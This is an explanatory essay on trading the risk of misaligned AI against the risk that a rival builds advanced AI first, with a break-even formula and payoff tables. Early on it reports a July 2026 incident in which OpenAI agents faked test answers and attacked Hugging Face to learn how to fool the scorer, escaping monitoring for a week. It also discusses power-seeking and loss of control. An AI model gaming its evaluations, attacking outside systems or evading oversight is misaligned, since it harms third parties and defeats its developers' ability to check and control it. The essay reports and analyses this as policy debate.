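# Weighing the risk of misaligned AI against the risk that a rival builds advanced AI first

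## What is being traded against what?

Advanced artificial intelligence carries two dangers that call for opposite policies. A developer might build a system that pursues goals nobody gave it and that nobody can stop. Or the system might do exactly what its owners want, and its owners might be people who should never have such power. Going slower leaves more time to prevent the first danger, but it also gives someone worse more time to build advanced AI first. People who take both dangers seriously have to weigh one against the other, and they reach very different conclusions.

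The choice became urgent in 2026. AI systems had begun to speed up the research that produces their successors, and in July a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday in September.

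### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It can happen because developers train a modern system by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than writing its goals directly, and hope that it learns the goals they had in mind. Sometimes the reward does not match the intended goal closely enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

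A misaligned system can do harm without malice or consciousness. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more power and no risk of being switched off. A capable system might therefore seek all of these whatever its goal, and harm people as a by-product. It is unsettled whether real systems will behave this way. In a 2023 review of the evidence, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat.

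The severe case is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a wider definition that includes people passively ceding control to machines that never resist them. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Below, "catastrophe" means permanent loss of human control over AI, or mass death caused by misaligned AI.

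The July attack was a small example of the problem. OpenAI had given its agents a set of cybersecurity exercises, a few of which may have been impossible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), investigators identified 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them helped attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had already found a way to fake answers to the exercises, and the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach.

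Nobody was hurt and OpenAI regained control, so the episode falls well short of a catastrophe. But it shows large-scale misaligned behaviour outside the laboratory that the developer's monitoring failed to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged in February that agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require, and the episode made that judgement out of date. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worries about a group of agents that is just as misaligned and much more capable.

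### Why being first might matter

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Many people who expect it think it could arrive soon after AI reaches ordinary human competence, because AI research is a mental task too. Better systems would do better AI research, which would produce even better systems.

Part of this loop is already running. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. The length of tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. People still chose most of the problems and judged the results. Favaro and Clark use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the stage when AI designs and builds its successor without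 human help, and they wrote that AI had not reached that stage.

If the leader can use its AI to build a better one while competitors work with weaker systems, a small lead might grow into one that no competitor can close. The owner of the strongest system might then gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to override every other state or company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares the resulting conflict to a war between humans and mice. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, since a very capable AI could perhaps find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch.

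Building advanced AI first may not bring a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to steal the leader's secrets before the leader benefits much from them, and sceptics note that even brilliant designs must still be procured and manufactured. If coming first brings only an ordinary commercial or military edge, few people would accept a serious risk of catastrophe to avoid coming second.

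### The wrong people in control

If a decisive advantage is possible and the winner's AI obeys, Amodei's fear in *The Adolescence of Technology* is a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Existing autocracies depend on human police, soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that limit. The threat may come from one's own side as well as from a rival. Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Next he lists democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies, including those like his own.

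A rival can control a superintelligence only if somebody has solved alignment, at least well enough for the system to obey. Misaligned AI is a danger to every competitor, whoever causes it, while an obedient superintelligence in a rival's hands is a disaster for the losers but may look like a triumph to the winner. Rendall and colleagues count war as a separate danger, since a state that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack first.

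### How speed connects the two

Rendall and colleagues argue that building powerful AI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely. A race therefore shortens the time available for alignment research and draws people and money away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety and for the public to debate the risks.

Extra time helps only if developers have something useful to do with it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes even another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a judgement, since nobody has yet measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

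The opposing risk is that a rival builds advanced AI first. Anthropic says it would welcome a workable slowdown, but warns that one that merely "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. A company near the front of the field has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the reasoning does not depend on who offers it. How much this risk matters depends on how far ahead one side is. Analysts measure a lead in months of model capability or in compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI). A developer two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety and still finish first, but almost any delay could lose first place for a developer only two months ahead.

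### Racing, pacing, halting and slowing alone

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible in order to be first. Both companies and states can race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended that the US race through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. That would be a government project, meaning a state-led effort that brings a country's frontier AI development together in one place or under one command.

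Pacing means slowing frontier research without halting it. Amodei's version would give companies time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. A halt stops frontier development for a fixed period or until developers meet some condition. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, explains why many in the industry prefer pacing. They believe that somebody will eventually build whatever can be built, so they consider an indefinite pause impractical but think slower progress might allow enough time for safeguards.

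Unilateral slowing means developing AI more slowly than one could, without any promise that rivals will do the same. A company can reduce its pace or halt completely, and it can do either alone or as part of an agreement. Anthropic observes that one laboratory could pause tomorrow, but that this would mainly change who is in front. The company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

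Most of the support for restraint in 2026 was conditional in this way. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing together. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side wants to slow without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. We can therefore infer little from the September endorsements about what any of these laboratories would do alone.

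### Who the rival is

The rival is the state or company that would take the lead if one's own side slowed down. People often mean different rivals, and the case for racing depends on which one they mean.

For many Americans the rival is an authoritarian state, usually China. They fear that its government would control a powerful AI and use it to dominate others. Moving faster addresses that fear directly if the state is trying to build advanced AI first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing towards superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

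A careless company poses a different danger, because it may cause a catastrophe by accident even if its owners have decent intentions. The danger depends on the rival's caution, meaning how much it would do, and give up, to avoid a catastrophe if it were in the lead. When several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everyone. Slowing down can then fail even as a safety measure, because the careless rival may cause the accident instead.

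A rival can also catch up by stealing or copying the leader's model. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying through distillation, in which a company sends another firm's model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The agencies say that these campaigns significantly shortened the companies' development times. Distillation captures some of a model's abilities, while stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces, would give the thief the model itself. Racing is a weak defence against either, since a leader who moves faster also gives the rival a better model to copy. Tighter security would protect the lead more directly.

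One firm could of course be all of these at once, careless, given to copying, and answerable to an authoritarian government.

### Two people who both say 20 percent

Ruth and Karl advise the same government, and both put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent if their country races. They also agree that slowing unilaterally would cut their own side's risk to 10 percent but give the rival a one-in-five chance of taking the lead. If it did, the rival would run the full 20 percent risk. Over 100 possible futures, these invented numbers give the following result.

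| Outcome | Racing | Slowing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20 | 12 |
| Own side succeeds | 80 | 72 |
| Rival succeeds | 0 | 16 |

Out of 100 futures, slowing replaces eight catastrophes and eight successes with sixteen futures under the rival. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what life under the rival would be like. If a success for one's own side scores 100 and a catastrophe scores 0, racing averages 80 for both advisers. Ruth thinks the rival would govern a powerful AI almost as well as her own country would, and scores a future under the rival at 90. Slowing then averages 86.4, so she wants to slow down. Karl expects permanent tyranny and scores that future at 10, which brings the average for slowing down to 73.6, so he wants to race.

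Their other assumptions matter just as much. If the rival is careless enough to run a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, slowing leaves the total at 20 catastrophes, the same as racing, and even Ruth prefers to race. If instead the lead is so long that the rival cannot catch up, slowing gives 90 successes and 10 catastrophes, and Karl then prefers to slow down. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe under racing above which slowing has the better expected outcome. It is about 5 percent for Ruth and 31 percent for Karl, if slowing always halves their own side's risk and the other original assumptions hold.

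## How do people argue from a risk of catastrophe to a race?

Karl wanted to race because he thought life under the rival would be almost as bad as a catastrophe. Few people who make this argument in public give numbers, but most rely on the same four premises.

1. Somebody will build advanced AI soon, whoever abstains.
2. The side that builds it first will gain great power over the others.
3. The rival would use that power worse than one's own side would, or would build the AI less carefully.
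4. One's own side can make the AI safe enough in time.
5. So one's own side should be first.

A person can be frightened of advanced AI and still want to build it quickly, because a careless rival that built it first might cause a catastrophe. But rushing to build it might cause the same catastrophe, so the argument needs premise 4 to rule that out.

### What would defeat each premise

Until recently, Amodei held a strong form of premise 1. According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026), he thought in January 2026 that slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. A verifiable agreement would defeat this premise, and so would evidence that the rival is not really trying or could not keep up the pace alone. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, offers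 some evidence that the rival could not keep up alone. It says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier partly by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and by distilling American models. If that is right, slower American progress would slow them somewhat too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave premise 2 its boldest form in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects those who have superintelligence to completely dominate those who do not. The idea had already helped shape the Biden administration's limits on China's access to chips, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some people in the debate over those limits believed the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at essentially every mental task, would gain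 irreversible dominance.

Premise 2 fails if a small lead in AI brings only a small advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model while another has AI running in more factories, vehicles and government offices. The advantage of a better model may also disappear when a competitor releases its next model.

Premise 3 contains two separate claims, and Amodei makes both in a passage of his September essay that Bauschard quotes. He says that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if these projects avoided catastrophe, they could dominate democracies by military force. The first claim fails if Chinese developers are as cautious as American ones, and the second fails if Chinese rule would be little worse than the alternative.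 *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the Chinese state as only "mildly more authoritarian" than the American one.

Premise 4 gets the least defence, though the whole argument depends on it. Aschenbrenner calls control of AI much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable problem, in a summary reproduced in BMann Consulting's notes on *Situational Awareness*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody is likely to solve it before AGI arrives if companies keep scaling up quickly. The premise requires a solution "in time", and racing shortens the time available. People in a hurry might fail to align a superintelligence that they could have aligned by working carefully.

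Even if all four premises are true, they do not determine how fast a side should develop AI, because a side with a long lead can stay ahead at well below full speed. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both use this point in their arguments.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate a decisive advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while tens of thousands of Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce the same mismatch, because billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thinks even a few months' lead might suffice if AI improves itself fast enough.

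Like Amodei, he fears a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. He gives a less common reason for trusting democracies, which is that he does not know what the right values are and so prefers political systems that leave room to experiment and correct mistakes.

His case also rests on safety. He expects extreme risks while AI is rapidly improving itself, and thinks the leader may have to pause for about six months in the middle of that period or move a large share of its compute to alignment research. He argues that a long lead would give the leader time to do this, while a country only just ahead would rush through the most dangerous period.

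Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty is fanciful. The US and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a government that breaks the treaty could win outright. He would therefore offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. In the meantime, he wants tight security at the laboratories and expects the government to take over the leading projects.

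This plan is weakest where it requires the leader to give up some of its lead. If a lead of months can be decisive, the leader has a strong reason never to give any of it up, and the rival has a strong reason to attack before the offer comes. Aschenbrenner accepts the second point and expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, rates them lower on politics than on computing and energy. He expected Washington to tighten security, but it has loosened export controls. Research on deceptive AI has also made his optimism about safety harder to defend.

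### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei started from a similar premise. In a 2024 passage that Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that supported it. Its adversaries would become increasingly isolated until they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand.

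Anthropic's May 2026 paper still aimed for democracies to lead, but it relied less on going faster. It called for tighter export controls and action against distillation, which would slow the rival, and for quicker adoption of AI in democracies. Anthropic thought these measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability. It also wanted a long lead for safety, because when competitors are close, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

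The same paper warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and described a continuing contest for advantage. This is hard to reconcile with premise 2, since a country that falls behind in a continuing contest can still catch up. Anthropic nevertheless argued for urgency, saying that the period for securing a lead would be short and that 2026 might be America's chance to break away. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes that the period is short. It points out that Amodei warned in January 2025 of transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and asks why the date has moved to 2028. The later date is a reason to be careful with policies that work only if one particular year is decisive, though it does not refute the forecast, especially as AI progress sped up sharply in the summer of 2026.

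In September 2026 Amodei changed his advice and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He was worried about AI's growing role in building its successors and about the July attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. The first step of his plan, and the only step Anthropic committed to, was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

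The argument for staying ahead still limits this plan. Bauschard reports that Amodei held that democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, which might otherwise pull ahead. This is Aschenbrenner's idea of using up the lead, now presented as a reason to slow down. If the lead is short, the plan allows very little slowing, however high the risk of catastrophe.

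*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in November. The outline includes risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a 14-day version of the speed limit already applies inside Anthropic. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes developers can build it safely.

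He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, so he would give up the race at some level of danger, though he does not put a number on it. He also objects to treating the risk as a throw of the dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully people build AI. That is a fair objection to quoting a single probability of catastrophe, but a developer still has to compare probabilities to judge how much risk remains at each speed.

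His view of premise 4 changed most between 2024 and 2026. He still thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but he no longer thinks his own side can make AI safe enough at the speed it was going. He has also softened premise 1, because he now thinks at least a coordinated slowdown is worth attempting.

Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but describing it as obedient to the Chinese state when he writes about China. The objection is only partly fair, because Amodei does say that a Chinese project might fail at alignment, but he does not say how likely that is. The more likely it is, the more a Chinese victory would resemble the catastrophe everyone wants to avoid rather than Chinese rule.

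### Officials who do not make the trade

Several leading American politicians also say that the US must beat China, but most of them use a simpler argument. They accept that the winner will gain great power and that China must not be the winner. They mostly treat the risk of a catastrophic accident as small or imaginary, so they have little to weigh against racing.

Donald Trump is the clearest case of someone who dismisses the risk and wants to race. The day after Amodei's September essay, he said that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He said some guardrails were possible, but added that "whoever wins with AI wins". Two weeks later, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared the fears to hoaxes and refused to slow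 down because America was "leading China by a lot". Someone who feared an accident would see a large lead as room to slow down. Trump's conclusion makes sense if slowing down would not make AI any safer. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, finds the same attitude among his allies, who call the safety concerns overblown or self-serving.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called in a March speech for America to move "at the speed that victory demands" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026). In September he rejected a moratorium, saying the US would lose its edge over China, as Reuters reported in *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He also said that companies were free to slow down voluntarily. These two statements are consistent only if he expects few companies to do so, since a voluntary slowdown by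 all of them would reduce America's lead as much as a compulsory one. Johnson supports independent auditors and more transparency. His position may soon matter less, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", argues similarly. In June he warned that overregulation could erase America's lead, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). That is a reasonable question for any single company, but it does not address the companies' reluctance to slow down alone.

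In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). But he does not dismiss accidents altogether. He told the laboratories to take responsibility for their risks and planned to propose a warning system with China for AI incidents (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on superintelligence that covers model testing and serious incidents but contains no commitment to slow down (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

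These politicians don't belong with the people who have weighed a serious risk of catastrophe and chosen to race anyway. The two groups would change their minds in response to different evidence. Proof that China was years behind might persuade Amodei to support a longer slowdown, but it would give Trump no reason to slow down, because he sees no danger that slowing down would reduce.

### Tegmark's suicide race

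In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues against the coalition strategy of 2024. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose enormously once either finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In his view, most of their alignment work trains models not to say bad things and leaves open what the models would do if they had the chance. He also expects a Western sprint to provoke a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners.

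Tegmark proposes that countries concentrate on "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. Any tool that met national safety standards could go on sale. Developers of AGI would have to wait until they could give a quantitative guarantee of safety, much as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must show that failures will be extremely rare. He thinks the US and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, without first having to trust the other.

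The best reply to Tegmark starts from his own definition. If both sides lose when either one finishes, a country that drops out saves nobody unless its rival stops too. Tegmark answers that no government wants to lose control of its country to a machine, but that argument holds only if the rival's leaders share his estimate of the danger. Leaders who believe they can control AGI would see an opportunity when the other side stopped. One reader of the essay replied that the winning move is agreement, which is different from refusing to play.

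Another reader suggested that the real dispute is whether loss of control is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. This reader put Amodei's estimate of an AI disaster at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that Amodei would put lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone who held those views could agree with Tegmark that loss of control is a serious danger and still support the coalition. Tegmark's strongest argument is that alignment is unlikely to be solved in time. If he is right, an American victory would not protect against either outcome.

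### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant most of what supporters of a race believe, namely that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner a decisive advantage, and that a rival is likely to race. They argue that racing is still a bad choice for the country that does it.

They first point to the many ways things can go wrong. Here they use "catastrophic" more broadly, for any event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Misaligned AI might take over, but a small group might also misuse an obedient AI, or a state might start a war to stop its rival from getting such an AI. Rapid disruption might cause society to break down, and competition might push people to hand over power to AI bit by bit. Solving alignment directly addresses only the first of these dangers. The others require laws, treaties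 and institutions, which take time to build, and the secrecy of a race hinders them.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that alignment research needs powerful models to study, and Amodei's account of why a pause was premature in 2023 supports this claim. But the need for powerful models is a reason to build them, not to replace them quickly.

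Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize the choice as a set of payoffs. The numbers below are the payoffs to one's own side, and only their order matters.

| Who races | Supporters' view | After counting the extra risks | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only one's own side | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides | 2 | 1 | 1 |

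Supporters see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. Counting the extra risks makes a two-sided race worse. The last change reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain. A slightly better AI might not be enough to overpower a rival who is close behind, and the rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centre. If AI improved itself very fast, the leader might lose control of it and so gain no advantage.

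Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their final numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if it makes the rival less likely to race. For example, if the rival has a 40 percent chance of racing when one's own side holds back, holding back has an average payoff of 1.8. Racing has a lower average payoff if it raises the rival's chance of racing above 60 percent. These results depend on numbers that were chosen only to rank the outcomes, but they show how much the argument depends on the rival's reaction.

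The authors do argue that restraint would change the rival's behaviour. In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download, so talk of a race could create one. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the situation many supporters of racing believe they are in. They also mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, holding back could be better than joining the race, even if the rival is certain to continue.

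### The same argument in Beijing

None of the premises mentions the United States, so a planner in Beijing can apply them with China as "one's own side". American writers and politicians have supplied much of the support for that argument. The coalition of 2024 openly aimed at military superiority over its adversaries, Anthropic wants to limit China's access to chips, and Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. The planner could also cite the July attack, which an American company's agents carried out, as evidence that the Americans are careless.

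Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two versions of the argument for racing. In the first, a state may race because a rival's decisive advantage would threaten its security. This reason applies to both countries, however each is governed. In the second, a state may race because the world would be better off if it won. That can be true of only one side, and Americans who call for a democratic lead usually mean something like this second version. China's leaders can conclude that they should race for their own security without accepting the American claim or making a similar one.

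If both governments follow this reasoning, each makes premise 1 true for the other, and both have less time to satisfy premise 4. Aschenbrenner expects an all-out Chinese effort once China's leaders understand what AGI would mean for their power. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that they might also move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Aschenbrenner and Amodei value a long American lead because it gives time for safety, but Beijing could then see that lead as its last chance to act.

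## How high must the risk be before slowing alone beats racing?

Most people in this debate say which danger they fear more, but few say how large one danger would have to be to outweigh the other. The break-even risks of 5 percent for Ruth and 31 percent for Karl held only for one invented set of assumptions. A short formula gives the break-even risk for any set. It is an illustration, much simpler than economists' published models, but anyone can enter their own numbers and see which ones matter.

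### Deriving the break-even risk

A catastrophe again scores 0. A safe win, in which a side builds advanced AI first and keeps control of it, now scores 1 rather than 100 for one's own side and v for the rival. Someone who sets v at 0.5 would be indifferent between a safe win by the rival and a coin toss between a safe win by their own side and a catastrophe. Someone who sets v below zero would prefer a catastrophe to a safe win by the rival.

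The calculation needs four more numbers:

- p is the chance of catastrophe if one's own side races. For simplicity, a side that races always finishes first.
- r is the fraction of that risk which slowing removes, as long as one's own side stays in front.
- q is the chance that slowing loses the lead.
- b is the chance that the rival causes a catastrophe if it leads.

Racing ends in catastrophe with probability p and in a safe win otherwise, so its average score is 1 − p.

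Slowing can go two ways. With probability 1 − q one's own side keeps the lead and faces the smaller risk (1 − r)p, which gives an average score of 1 − (1 − r)p. With probability q the rival takes the lead. It avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − b, and the result then scores v, so this branch averages (1 − b)v. Altogether, slowing scores

(1 − q)[1 − (1 − r)p] + q(1 − b)v.

Slowing is better when this exceeds 1 − p. Moving everything that contains p to the left gives

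p[1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)] > q[1 − (1 − b)v].

The bracket on the left multiplies out to q + r − qr, so slowing is better when

**p > q[1 − (1 − b)v] / (q + r − qr).**

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. The numerator is the chance of losing the lead multiplied by how much worse a future under the rival is than a safe win. The denominator is the share of one's own racing risk that slowing removes, either by making the project safer or by letting the rival take the lead.

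As a base case, suppose that slowing has a 20 percent chance of losing the lead and otherwise halves the risk. Suppose also that the rival has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a safe win by the rival is worth half as much as one's own. The numerator is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.13 and the denominator is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the break-even risk is about 22 percent. Under these assumptions, someone who puts the risk of racing at 30 percent should slow down, because slowing scores 0.75 and racing scores 0.70. At 15 percent they should race, because racing scores 0.85 and slowing scores 0.81.

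Ruth and Karl assumed that the rival would run the same risk as their own side did when racing. Here the rival's risk, b, is a separate number, because a rival may be more or less careful. Setting b equal to p in the base case would lower the break-even risk slightly, to 20 percent.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their base values.

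| Change | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Base case | 22% |
| Slowing removes only a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1) | 46% |
| Slowing has an even chance of losing the lead (q = 0.5) | 43% |
| The rival never causes a catastrophe (b = 0) | 17% |
| The rival always causes one (b = 1) | 33% |
| The rival's safe win is nearly as good as one's own (v = 0.9) | 12% |
| The rival's safe win is worse than a catastrophe (v = −1) | 57% |

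How much delay reduces the risk matters about as much as the size of the lead. Someone who thinks alignment research is making no progress may therefore have less reason to slow down alone than someone who thinks another year would solve most of the problem. If slowing removed none of the risk, the break-even risk would be 65 percent, and the choice would depend only on whether one would rather have the rival in front.

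A more reckless rival raises the threshold, so evidence that the other side is careless is a reason to go faster. Frightening evidence about AI may therefore not make countries slow down. The same reasoning gives developers a reason to believe they are safer than their rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes three cases in which someone justified speeding up by claiming to be better at safety than the competition. In one, Elon Musk founded xAI because he thought OpenAI and Google were building misaligned systems. Each such founder believes that b is larger than p, and they cannot all be right about each other.

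The effect of recklessness reverses when v is negative, meaning that someone would rather see a catastrophe than a rival's victory. That person has less to fear from a rival who is likely to fail.

The break-even risk also depends on how much one slows down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that research time improves safety with diminishing returns, so the first months of delay help most. If that is right, a modest slowdown might remove a quarter of the risk with only a 5 percent chance of losing the lead, which would put its break-even risk at 11 percent. A very long slowdown that removed 70 percent of the risk but had a 60 percent chance of losing the lead would have a break-even risk of 44 percent. Rejecting a long pause therefore does not by itself justify racing. At a risk of 15 percent, for example, the modest slowdown beats racing even though the base-case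 slowdown does not.

### Putting published estimates into the formula

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a worked example that includes the risk from racing and the risk from going slower. It covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and superintelligence. At full speed, this period lasts a year and a half and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Under a "safety-case regime", outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate the danger at each company, and the government sets a ceiling on it. This lowers the risk to about 40 percent, so r is about 0.47.

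The group offers these numbers only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of this transition and the difficulty of alignment. The 40 percent figure also assumes that the US stays ahead of China throughout, which amounts to setting q to zero. The formula gives the value of q above which racing would be the better choice.

Racing at a 75 percent risk scores 0.25. With b at 0.3 and v at 0.5, a future under the rival scores 0.35, so slowing is better even if it means the rival is certain to build advanced AI first.

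This result depends on the rival being far more careful than one's own side. A rival that also sprinted might run the same 75 percent risk, and a future under it would then score only 0.125. In that case, slowing would be better only if the chance of losing the lead was below about 74 percent. That threshold is still high, which is why people who accept such risk estimates tend to find the case for racing baffling.

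The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and adds a lower case in which the risk falls from 25 percent to 10 percent. The 25 percent is the probability that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Gan considers it cautious here because a full-speed transition should be more dangerous than the average future.

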